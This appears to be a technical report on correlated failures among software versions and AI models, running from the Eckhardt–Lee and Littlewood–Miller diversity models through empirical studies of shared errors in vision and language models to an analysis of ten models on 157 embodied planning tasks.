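Voting does even worse for the robot policies. If three policies each failed independently in 5.9% of scenes, a majority would fail in 1.0% of scenes, but in the example a majority fails in 5.0%. Each policy has a 50% chance of failing in a hard scene, so the majority does too, and adding voters can't bring the overall failure rate below 5%. If more than half of the versions fail in some situation, adding voters makes failure there more likely. A backup system that needs only one policy to succeed doesn't have this problem. With three policies, it would fail in 1.25% of scenes.

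### The Littlewood–Miller model

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that both teams draw their versions from the same population. A project manager can instead require the teams to use different programming languages, algorithms or test methods, which is called forced diversity. Littlewood and Miller represent each method by its own population of versions, so a situation x has difficulty θ_A(x) for method A and θ_B(x) for method B.

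The derivation is almost the same as before. In a given situation, a version from A and a version from B both fail with probability θ_A(x) θ_B(x). Averaging over situations gives

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If those situations tend to be easier for the other method, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. When the two methods are identical, the covariance is the variance of θ, and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's.

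Suppose that the developer now has two training methods whose hard scenes don't overlap. In 80% of scenes both methods have a difficulty of 0.01. Another 10% are hard for A alone, with θ_A = 0.5 and θ_B = 0.01, and the remaining 10% are hard for B alone. Each policy still fails in 5.9% of scenes, but both fail in only

0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00108,

or 0.11% of scenes. That is less than a third of the 0.35% expected under independence and about a twenty-third of the rate for two policies from one method.

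This advantage disappears quickly if some scenes are hard for both methods. The next table keeps each policy's failure rate at 5.9% and changes only the overlap.

| Scenes that are hard for both methods | Both policies fail | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.11% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.35% | 1.0 |
| 2% | 0.59% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 1.3% | 3.8 |
| 10% (complete overlap) | 2.5% | 7.2 |

For two methods to fail together less often than independent methods would, they must share fewer than a tenth of their hard scenes. Each method therefore has to do better than its own average where the other is weak, and merely having different weaknesses is not enough. Any scene that is hard for both methods, such as one where a box hides the requested mug, raises the covariance.

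### Choosing a second method

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from two sets of experimental programs. The correlation was positive in the Knight–Leveson data and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the three researchers call rather contrived. The second result shows that a negative correlation is possible, but finding it took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, more than any ordinary project would have.

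Even with positive covariance, a second method can be worth having. Suppose two versions from A would fail together as often as two versions from B. Then one from each will, on average, fail together no more often than either of those pairs. The proof takes one line. The square (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so its average isn't either, and expanding it gives

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2.

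A developer who is building two versions and has no reason to prefer either of two methods should therefore use one method for each version. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, when a system succeeds as long as at least one version does, the versions should be spread as evenly as possible over the available methods, other things being equal. For example, five versions built with three methods should be split two, two and one rather than three, one and one.

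If one method is clearly worse overall, whether to use it as a backup depends on where it fails. Suppose method C fails in 20% of the scenes that A finds easy but in only 10% of those that A finds hard. Its policies fail in 19% of scenes overall, over three times as often as A's. Yet a policy from A and a policy from C both fail in only 0.68% of scenes, compared with 2.5% for two policies from A. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different method may be so unreliable that it still fails often in the situations A finds hard. A second policy from A would then be the better backup.

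They suggest choosing methods of equal average quality that are strong on different classes of situations. In practice, developers seldom know these strengths. They usually know which mistakes people tend to make with a method, but not how often those mistakes cause failures in use. Choices may also interact, so a manager cannot identify the most diverse combination just from knowing how two languages differ and how two test methods differ.

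Forced diversity can even make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose that dark, wet and cluttered scenes each make up 2% of the total and don't overlap. Policies from method A always fail in dark and wet scenes, those from B in wet and cluttered ones, and those from C in cluttered and dark ones, and none of them fails anywhere else. Each policy fails in 4% of scenes, and so does a vote among three policies from A. A vote among one policy from each method fails in 6%, because two of the three fail in every dark, wet or cluttered scene. But at least one of the three succeeds in every scene, so they would make a perfect backup system if something could always tell which policy was right.

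### What the averages leave out

Both models give averages over the versions that a process might produce, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two versions may never fail on the same input even if the model predicts independence for the population they come from. Such a pair doesn't contradict the model, just as two heads in a row don't prove that a coin is biased.

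Suppose, as an extreme case, that 5% of the policies from some process have a defect that makes them fail in every scene, and the other 95% never fail. Every scene then has a difficulty of 0.05, so the variance in difficulty across scenes is zero and the average pair satisfies the multiplication rule exactly, with a joint failure rate of 0.25%. But no actual pair has that rate, because one pair in 400 fails together in every scene and the rest never fail together.

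A version of the formula still applies to two finished policies that each always respond the same way to the same situation. The two lists of ones and zeros used to compute phi replace the difficulties, and the covariance of those lists is J − pq, the numerator of phi. The models don't predict this covariance for a given pair of policies.

Average failure rates can understate how much diversity helps a cautious buyer. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical process whose single versions fail once in 1,000 demands on average, while pairs fail together half as often. This average gain is small, but an assessor in their example could be 99% confident that a single version fails no more than once in 100 demands and that a pair fails no more than once in 1,000. This would happen if the good versions all shared the same few faults and the bad ones had additional faults in different places.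 The second version would then mainly protect the buyer from an unusually bad first one.

Predicting a failure rate with either model requires the difficulty function θ(x), which is rarely known. Estimating it for even one situation takes many independently developed versions, and a project that needs two versions won't pay for 50. The models are more useful for comparing ways of organising the work and for showing why we need further evidence before multiplying two versions' failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

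### Shared requirements, tests and components

The derivations also assume that the two draws are independent, but in real projects they seldom are. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, call this the independent sampling assumption and examine what happens when it fails.

The independence assumption fails when something that could have turned out differently affects both versions. For example, a manager may send both teams the same clarification of the specification, or have both programs tested on the same randomly chosen cases. If the clarification happens to be misleading, both versions become more likely to fail in the same situations. Other things that teams have in common don't violate the assumption. If all programmers learn from the same textbooks and have the same blind spots, the situations they overlook have a high θ, and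 the original formulas already include the effect.

Let E stand for such a common influence. Once its value is known, the versions again fail independently in each situation. Averaging over the possible values of E gives the probability that both fail in x:

θ_AB(x) = θ_A(x) θ_B(x) + Cov_E(θ_A(x), θ_B(x)).

The added covariance measures whether the values of E that make x harder for one version also make it harder for the other. The overall joint failure rate includes the average of this covariance over situations, in addition to the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

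In the picking example, the common influence could be a backbone. Suppose that half of the hard scenes contain glass and the other half are dark. Policies built on backbone 1 fail in 90% of the glass scenes and 10% of the dark ones, and for backbone 2 the figures are reversed. Policies built on either backbone fail in 5.9% of scenes overall. If a developer chooses a backbone by tossing a coin, θ is 0.5 in every hard scene, as before. How often two policies fail together then depends on how their developers choose.

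| Choice of backbone | Both fail in a hard scene | Both fail overall |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss decides for both developers | 41% | 4.1% |
| Each developer tosses a coin | 25% | 2.5% |
| The developers must use different backbones | 9% | 0.9% |

In hard scenes, two policies are expected to fail together 25% of the time if their developers choose backbones independently. Sharing a backbone raises that rate to 41%, and requiring different backbones lowers it to 9%. Two developers who coordinate to be different can therefore do better than two who never communicate. Salako and Strigini make the same point about a manager who lets teams choose their own algorithms but doesn't let them choose the same one.

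They also prove that if two teams use the same process, replacing a common influence with two independent draws of the same kind never makes the average pair worse. For example, testing two programs with separate suites generated by the same procedure is, on average, at least as good as testing both with one suite. If the processes differ, the result holds only when the influence affects both versions in the same direction, as a changed deadline probably would.

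The theorem holds only if everything else stays the same, which is hard to arrange. Dropping a shared test altogether would also remove a common influence, but it would leave more faults in both programs. Popov and Littlewood show that if testers detect and correct every failure, testing can only lower the difficulty of each situation. Testing may still make difficulty more or less even across situations, and they don't know what would guarantee that it becomes more even.

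Communication between teams can spread shared errors, but it can also remove them. Boeing decided against separately developed software versions for its 777 aircraft because keeping the teams apart would have restricted contact between software and system engineers, an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Salako and Strigini object that a project can have some diversity without isolating its teams completely, but they have no general rule for when a conversation between teams removes more shared errors than it spreads.

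### Measuring difficulty with contest programs

For almost 20 years, the difficulty function was mainly theoretical, because nobody had enough programs written to the same specification. Programming contests eventually supplied them. The Online Judge, a website run by the University of Valladolid in Spain, lets anyone submit solutions to published problems and checks them automatically. Its organiser, Miguel Revilla, gave researchers access to more than 2.5 million programs for about 1,500 problems.

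In 2004, Julian Bentley, Peter Bishop and Meine van der Meulen used some of these programs to measure a difficulty function. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), includes the study. The programs calculated a displacement from a velocity and a time. The researchers ran every program on all 40,401 possible inputs, combining whole-number velocities from −100 to 100 with whole-number times from 0 to 200. For each input, the share of programs that failed estimates θ.

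The first analysis covered 2,529 programs, each an author's first attempt. About 76% were correct. Of the rest, 201 failed on every input and 90 answered only the first line of the input file correctly. Another 189 failed whenever the velocity was negative. The website had published two versions of the specification, and one asked for distance, which is never negative, instead of displacement.

The resulting difficulty function was almost flat, apart from a step where the velocity turns negative. It also dipped where the velocity or the time was zero, because many wrong formulas still give the right answer there. The table shows how close the average pair came to independence.

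| Programs | Average failure rate | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 18.6% | 3.61% | 3.47% |
| First attempts, without the specification error | 16.1% | 2.60% | 2.60% |
| Final attempts | 6.4% | 0.42% | 0.41% |

This is about as close to independence as the Eckhardt–Lee model allows, but it is an average over pairs and gives little assurance about any single pair. Most of the faulty programs failed on all or nearly all inputs, like the defective policies in the extreme case above, so two of them would fail together on almost every input. The average is good because most pairs contain at least one correct program. Among the final attempts, 92% of programs were correct, so only 0.64% of pairs consisted of two faulty ones.

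Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen suggest that all inputs may be equally difficult when one simple formula covers them. When different inputs need different formulas, they expect inputs that share a formula to be equally difficult, but difficulty to vary between formulas. They present this as a conjecture from a single example.

In another contest problem, difficulty seems to vary more between inputs. Given two numbers, the program must find the longest of certain number sequences that start anywhere between them. Many programmers assumed that the first number would be the smaller one, and the most common type of faulty program failed on 49% of the test inputs for this reason. Van der Meulen found that a few such mistakes largely determined the shape of the difficulty function, and that the shape changed as programmers corrected their programs. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in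 a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) used both models to analyse 36,123 programs written to one specification.

The thesis covers more than 60 problems. To imitate better development, van der Meulen removed the least reliable programs from each collection step by step. Pairs from unreliable collections failed almost independently, but as the remaining programs became more reliable, their failures became more correlated. Using a pair of reliable programs reduced the failure rate by a factor of around 100 on average. If failures were independent, the factor would be 1 divided by the failure rate of a single program, so it would keep growing as the programs improved.

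Forced diversity had mixed results. Pairing programs in different languages (C, C++ and Pascal) helped only a little more than pairing programs in the same language. The only striking difference in the faults was that Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes in a common type of loop that C and C++ programmers often got wrong. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (Popov, Stankovic and Strigini, 2012) tested combinations of required differences on a large population of programs. Some combinations did much better than leaving diversity to chance, but the gains varied widely between combinations and problems. The researchers reject simple rules such as "the more diversity the better".

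Contest programs are short, many are probably written by students, and the researchers had no control over how the programmers worked. Van der Meulen therefore makes no claims about larger programs. The measurements still show that difficulty functions can be nearly flat or very uneven, depending on the task and the mistakes programmers tend to make on it.

### The development process of a trained policy

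These models were made for software written by people. Applying them to robot policies, as the examples above do, requires deciding what counts as the development process. A new version can come from training with a new seed, collecting a new dataset or going to a new vendor. Each of these draws from a different population of versions, so the same scene can have a different value of θ for each.

| A new version comes from | What stays fixed | θ(x) is the probability of failure in x for |
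|---|---|---|
| a new seed | data, backbone and training method | another run of the same training |
| a new dataset | the way of collecting data, the backbone and the training method | a policy trained on newly collected data |
| a new vendor | the task, and whatever vendors have in common | a policy from a randomly chosen vendor |

A policy trained with a new seed is useful as a backup only in scenes where some training runs succeed and others fail. Suppose a dataset contains no dark scenes. Nearly every policy trained on it might fail in the dark, whatever the seed, so θ, the probability that a trained policy fails in a given scene, would be close to 1 there. In scenes the data cover well, θ might be close to 0. If θ were exactly 0 or 1 in every scene, θ² would equal θ, so two policies would both fail as often as one does, and the second would add no protection.

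A newly collected dataset might include dark scenes by chance. Salako and Strigini's theorem applies directly here, with the dataset as the common influence. If developers collect two datasets separately but in the same way, and train one policy on each, the two policies will, on average, fail together no more often than two policies trained on the same dataset. This holds only if the new data are as good and plentiful as the old. Splitting one dataset in half would also give each policy its own data, but might make both policies worse.

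The right model depends on whether the buyer has already chosen the vendors. For a vendor picked at random, θ reflects whatever is common in the industry, such as a popular backbone or a habit of recording demonstrations in tidy rooms. The Littlewood–Miller model, which gives each vendor its own difficulty function, fits two particular vendors better. If they are known to use the same backbone, its effect belongs in both functions. If the buyer doesn't know which backbones they use, the possibility that they share one belongs in Salako and Strigini's extra covariance. In the example with glass and dark scenes, either calculation gives 4.1% for a shared backbone.

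Some policies choose their movements partly at random. Salako and Strigini note that the models can allow for this by giving each version a probability of failure in each situation instead of a one or a zero. θ then averages over the randomness in both movement and development, and the two can be separated only by repeated runs of the same policy.

Retraining a policy with another seed takes far less human work than having another team of programmers write a new version, so a developer could estimate θ across seeds by training a few dozen policies and running them all on the same scenes. The estimate would apply only to that data, backbone and training method, so it could show where nearly every run fails, but not whether another vendor's policy would fail there too.

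## Shared errors in the vision and language models behind robot policies

Measuring a difficulty function for trained networks requires many networks that have taken the same test. Image classification has these, and its networks take little enough compute to train that researchers can change one factor and hold the others fixed. The results are relevant to robot policies because a VLA starts from a vision-language model, which combines an image network with a language model. The evidence is indirect, since naming a mug in a photo is a different task from picking up a mug.

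### Changing one factor at a time in image networks

The most useful controlled comparison is *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), which tested ResNet-50, a standard image network, against dozens of others on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. ResNet-50 labels about 76% of the test images correctly. The main comparison included only networks with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy would not be mistaken for effects of training. For each pair, the researchers counted the images that only one of the two networks got right. If the networks failed independently, these would make up about 36% of the images.

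The table shows some of the pairs. Its last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies. The paper's own counts of shared failures, which cover three pairs, are lower but show the same trend.

| What differs from ResNet-50 | Second network | Only one is right | Both are wrong | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 19.6% | 3.5 |
| architecture | MobileNet-V2 | 10.3% | 18.1% | 3.3 |
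| architecture | ViT-B/16 | 14.7% | 17.3% | 2.9 |
| training objective | SimCLR | 12.8% | 17.7% | 3.1 |
| architecture, larger ImageNet | ViT-S/16 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 3.2 |
| dataset and objective | CLIP-S | 16.9% | 15.6% | 2.7 |
| dataset and objective | ALIGN | 23.0% | 12.7% | 2.2 |

Retraining a model with a new seed does very little to prevent shared errors. When ResNet-50 fails, a retrained copy also fails 82% of the time. ALIGN fails in 53% of the cases where ResNet-50 fails, which is much lower but still about twice ALIGN's overall failure rate.

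Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that errors overlap less as training differs more. In their ranking, a new seed makes the least difference, followed by settings such as the learning rate, then architecture, training objective and dataset. The top of this ranking depends on CLIP and ALIGN, which differ from ResNet-50 in several ways at once. They were trained on images from other sources and learned to match them with captions instead of sorting them into categories. Gains were smaller for SimCLR, which changed the objective but kept the ImageNet images, and for ViT-S/16, which was trained on a larger version of ImageNet. ViT-B/16, which changed the architecture but kept ResNet-50's training data, gained slightly more than either.

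*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) isolates the effect of the dataset more cleanly. It compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with another trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints the images so that texture no longer identifies the object. Their errors were less alike than those of two different architectures both trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that a dataset contains shortcuts, and that any sufficiently flexible network will find them. One such shortcut would be a background that nearly always appears with one kind of object.

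The networks that were trained differently also had different strengths, which is what a second method needs in the Littlewood–Miller model. CLIP did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature. Combining ResNet-50 with even a weak version of CLIP, which labelled only 63% of images correctly, raised accuracy from ResNet-50's 76% to about 78%.

### Images that every network gets wrong

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) got a more pessimistic result in *Trivial or impossible*. They started from a smaller network, ResNet-18, and usually changed one thing at a time, such as the seed, the order of the training images, the learning rate or the architecture. In one variation, the networks learned from separate parts of the same dataset.

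They compared the results using error consistency, a measure from 2020. It takes the share of images on which two networks are both right or both wrong, c_obs, and compares it with the share that independence would give, c_exp. For accuracies a₁ and a₂,

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

κ uses the same scale as phi, and the two are equal when both networks are equally accurate.

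κ stayed around 0.7 regardless of what the researchers changed. The networks averaged 69% accuracy, so at that κ, when one failed, another would fail about 79% of the time. All 13 networks mislabelled the same 14.3% of images, and all 13 got 48.2% right. If every image were equally hard and the networks failed independently, all 13 would fail on fewer than one image in a million. Results were similar for 11 networks chosen to be as different as possible, including CLIP. Nearly all of these failed on the same 11.5% of images, and nearly all succeeded on another 46%.

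θ is therefore close to 0 or 1 for most images, which is the worst case for a second version. Wrong labels in the dataset explain only a small part of this. The images that every network gets wrong tend to show several objects at once, or one object in an unusual way. People shown one of these images beside an easy one could tell which was which 81% of the time, so an operator might predict some of the scenes in which every policy will perform poorly.

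When images with near-unanimous results were removed, κ fell sharply, coming close to zero for many pairs. Training differences therefore matter mainly for images of medium difficulty. But a robot can't skip the hard scenes, so a backup has to handle scenes of every difficulty.

The two 2021 studies disagree less than they seem to. Converted to phi, the first study's figure is 0.77 for a new seed and roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for a new architecture, so changing the architecture reduces the overlap somewhat but leaves most of it. The larger reductions came from training networks on a different source of images. In the second study, splitting ImageNet into separate parts made almost no difference. Collecting a second set of demonstrations in the same rooms with the same operators may be closer to splitting one dataset than to finding a new one.

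*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) builds on the Littlewood–Miller model and adds damaged images. Drawing lines across the images reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 35% and a vision transformer's from 81% to 61%. Architecture seems to matter more in bad conditions, although these accuracies don't show how much the networks' failures overlap. The study also covered all 364 possible groups of three from 14 networks. On undamaged images, majority voting made most groups less accurate than their best member. Averaging the networks' numerical outputs worked better.

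*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for κ by resampling the test data and found κ too noisy to separate one model from another, which is a reason for caution about small differences in κ. Mahner (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, searched 162 vision models for internal features that recur across models. Differences in architecture, objective, training data, size and accuracy did not explain which features recurred. However, two networks with the same features can still make different mistakes.

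### Shared data and unlucky seeds

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a theoretical paper, examines why retraining with a new seed helps so little and when it might help more. A network can fail on an input because its training data were unrepresentative or because its seed was unlucky. A new seed can correct only the second problem.

Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a glass mug, and a developer records 3,000 scenes at random. The chance that none contains a glass mug is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Reducing the chance to 0.1% would take about 6,900 scenes. Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of increase is unavoidable in the worst case, where the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to push the probability that all versions fail on a given input below γ.

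Replicable learning algorithms are an exception. With its seed fixed, such an algorithm nearly always produces the same result from different samples of data. Its failures therefore depend mostly on the seed, so several runs with different seeds on one dataset can compensate for one another's failures almost as well as runs on separate datasets. The proof is for yes-or-no classifiers, and ordinary neural-network training has no such guarantee.

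### Vision-language models

Vision-language models are closer to robot policies, and recent studies found that their errors overlap heavily too. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 of these models, from eight families, on three sets of questions about pictures. On the largest set, with about 20,000 questions, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Some models within a family are closely related, including three adaptations of Qwen models of the same size, so the cross-family figure is more relevant to a buyer who has already ruled out near copies.

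Bugaud turns these correlations into an effective number of independent voters. If every pair among m models had the same correlation r, this number would be

m / (1 + (m − 1)r²).

With r = 0.53, the effective number of independent models could never exceed 1/0.53², or about 3.6, however many models were added to the vote. For the 17 models, it was 2.9. This number summarises the correlations and doesn't mean that three independent models would be just as accurate.

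Voting improved the score only slightly. The best single model scored 86.3% and a vote weighted by accuracy scored 86.7%, but picking the best answer any model gave to each question would have scored 95.1%. On 2.5% of questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Giving each model family a single vote corrected about a quarter of these errors but introduced about as many on other questions.

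The largest commercial models also share errors. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that two frontier models both failed on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. If the two models are equally accurate, each fails on about half of the questions the other gets wrong. GPT-5 assigned both models' mistakes to the same category in 71% to 76% of the shared failures. This suggests a common cause, though it relies on one language model's judgement of the others.

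On some tasks, nearly every model fails. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) showed 16 models two views of an object made of coloured blocks and asked how many blocks there were of each colour. People got every count right for 93.3% of the objects, and the best model for 7.2%. Any two of these models therefore fail together on at least 85% of objects, but their dependence ratio cannot exceed 1.08, which is close to the value of 1 expected if they failed independently.

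Further training on 800 examples reduced this weakness in one model, raising its score from 3.0% to 68.6% without any change to the part that processes images. Developers also train a backbone further when they turn it into a policy, so a weakness shared by several backbones may or may not remain in the policies.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests can show whether two models make the same mistake, as well as whether both fail. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of test results. One, HELM, covers 71 language models and about 14,000 questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In the other collection, from Hugging Face, 349 models answered about 12,000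 questions, most with ten options. There the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both models fail. They matter most for voting, because a backup that is also wrong doesn't help, even if its wrong answer is different.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. In the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture. In the HELM data, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The published coefficients imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree 13.5 points more often than two average models, even if they come from different companies.

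Models bought from different companies aren't necessarily different. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This agreement weakened majority voting, which was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a system that could always recognise the right answer among the models' answers would have reached that score.

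Seeds and families matter for language models much as they do for image networks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers. Two graders trained from the same base model with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while pairs of different models averaged 0.24. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that taking models from different families reduced the correlation only from 0.421 to 0.378 by one measure and from 0.364 to 0.295 by another. Both reductions were statistically significant, but neither would make a backup much more likely to work when the first model fails.

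### CAPA and the effect of capability

Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that separates the two cases, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as error consistency,

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

but the two terms now have different definitions. A language model gives each option a probability. For one question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Averaging it over all questions gives c_obs.

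The other term, c_exp, is the agreement expected from independent models. Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If a question has n options and each model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong ones, then

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1).

If the number of options varies, 1/(n − 1) becomes an average over the questions.

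Suppose two models always answer with certainty, each is right on 80% of four-option questions, and both are wrong on 10%. Then c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they choose the same wrong option whenever both fail, c_obs is 0.80 and κₚ is 0.42. If they always choose different wrong options, c_obs is 0.70 and κₚ is 0.13. Error consistency is 0.375 in both cases, so CAPA is the better guide for a vote. For a backup, CAPA can make a pair look safer than it is, because choosing different wrong options lowers κₚ even though both models still fail on 10% of questions.

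Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, so that models derived from one another would not distort the result. Average similarity rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

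Unequal difficulty could produce such a trend even if the models weren't converging. In the previous section's shelf-picking example, improving the policies only in the easy scenes would raise phi from 0.39 to 0.46, because a larger share of the remaining failures would fall in the hard scenes. Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains their trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But that check doesn't measure how much similarity would remain if the baseline gave every question its own difficulty.

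### How much of the overlap is difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried such a baseline. They borrowed a model from educational testing, item response theory, which gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

Φ(aᵢsⱼ + dᵢ).

Here sⱼ is the model's ability, and dᵢ is higher for easier questions. The value aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Given these values, the baseline assumes that the models succeed or fail independently. The researchers count any remaining correlation as excess.

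The first experiment used HELM and a larger set of Hugging Face results, with 451 models. When the baseline accounted for differences in the models' ability but not in the questions' difficulty, the models' results were strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. When the baseline also accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

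Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts correlated errors when some questions are harder than others. This correlation appears as excess if the baseline assumes that all questions are equally difficult, but it is expected if the baseline allows difficulty to vary.

The models may still have more in common than trouble with hard questions. A question's difficulty is estimated only from how often the models in the study get it wrong, so the estimate depends on which models are included. In the second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the others were neural networks and logistic regressions. When the analysis included only the forests, their errors seemed almost uncorrelated, because any case that forests tend to get wrong counted as a hard case. The correlation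 among the forests appeared when the researchers added the other models, which succeeded on some of those cases.

The same happened in HELM, where OpenAI's models looked nearly independent when analysed alone and more correlated as models from other companies were added. A difficulty function is always defined relative to a development process, and OpenAI's may differ from the industry's. If all available models come from similar processes, a weakness they share cannot be distinguished from a hard question.

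The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any set of results look independent. Even exact copies of a model can look independent, because the baseline can give each question a success probability of 0 or 1. They therefore advise analysts to use theory to decide what the baseline is allowed to explain, try several reasonable baselines, and include models from varied sources.

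For HELM, Jo and colleagues cannot tell whether the models are close to independent or too similar for the question to be answered. The Hugging Face results are clearer because the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families, and strength in particular subjects did not explain the split. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity in that collection comes from shared origins.

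### What difficulty means for redundancy

The argument about baselines is about why the models fail together, and it doesn't change how often they do. Suppose two models each fail on 20% of questions, and both fail on the same 12%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 4%, so the dependence ratio is 3. Even if differences in question difficulty explained the whole excess, leaving no residual correlation, both models would still fail on 12% of questions. The second model could correct at most 40% of the first one's failures, compared with 80% if failures were independent.

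The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If a weakness belongs to one family of models, a backup from another family may cover it. If the picture is too dark for anything to recognise the mug, switching models won't help, but a lamp or another sensor might. A third kind of weakness affects all current models but isn't inherent in the task. Counting the coloured blocks is an example, because people did it correctly from the same images. Comparing models only with each other would have made those questions look impossible. For a robot with such a weakness, a person watching the camera feed could be a better backup than any second model.

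## Ten AI models on the same 157 embodied planning tasks

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports how far the successes of ten vision-language models overlapped on the same tasks in simulated homes and laboratories. Its benchmark, the Embodied Agent Arena, tests whether models can carry out tasks rather than answer questions about pictures.

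### The models and the tasks

The models come from five developers: OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol), Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5), Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon), Alibaba (three Qwen models) and DeepSeek (V4.1 Flash). None is a trained action policy. Each reads a goal and some observations, then chooses from the operations a simulator offers or writes code that calls them. The simulator's functions carry out most of the movement, so failures here come mostly from wrong decisions and seldom from poorly executed movements.

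Each of the ten models had one attempt at each of 157 planning tasks, which came from six older benchmarks. All ten used the same harness, the software that passes observations to a model, runs its code and returns the result. The harness adds no perception or control. When an attempt ends, a checker inspects the final state, regardless of what the model reported.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of task | Astra solved | Gemini 4 solved | All ten failed |
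|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 73 | science experiments in text | 64 | 52 | 2 |
| VirtualHome | 21 | household programs in symbols | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| ALFRED | 20 | household chores with images | 15 | 14 | 2 |
| ALFWorld | 20 | household chores with images | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| HumanCLAW | 13 | walking and sitting with images | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| DiscoveryWorld | 10 | scientific discovery in text | 10 | 6 | 0 |
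| Total | 157 | | 126 | 110 | 15 |

Only 53 of the tasks involve camera images, so "embodied" is a generous word for the rest.

### How far the failures overlap

Astra solved 126 tasks, the most of any single model. The best of the 45 possible pairs, Astra and Gemini 4, solved 137 between them, and all ten models together covered 142, leaving 15 that no model solved. Only eight tasks were solved by every model, and seven of those were in VirtualHome.

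Huang and colleagues don't compare these figures with independence, but their success counts are enough to do it. (All the expected numbers in this section are calculations from those counts.) Astra failed on 31 tasks and Gemini 4 on 47. If they had failed independently, both would have failed on

31 × 47 / 157 ≈ 9.3 tasks.

Both models failed on 20 tasks. The dependence ratio is about 2.2, and phi is about 0.37. This overlap is unlikely to be due to chance, since 20 is nearly five standard deviations above the number expected if the failures were independent.

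Gemini 4 solved 11 of the 31 tasks that Astra failed, or 35%. It solved 70% of all tasks, so it would have solved about 22 of those 31 if the two models' failures were independent. Eleven is an optimistic estimate of how many failures Gemini 4 could fix as a backup on a real robot, because here it started each task afresh instead of taking over partway.

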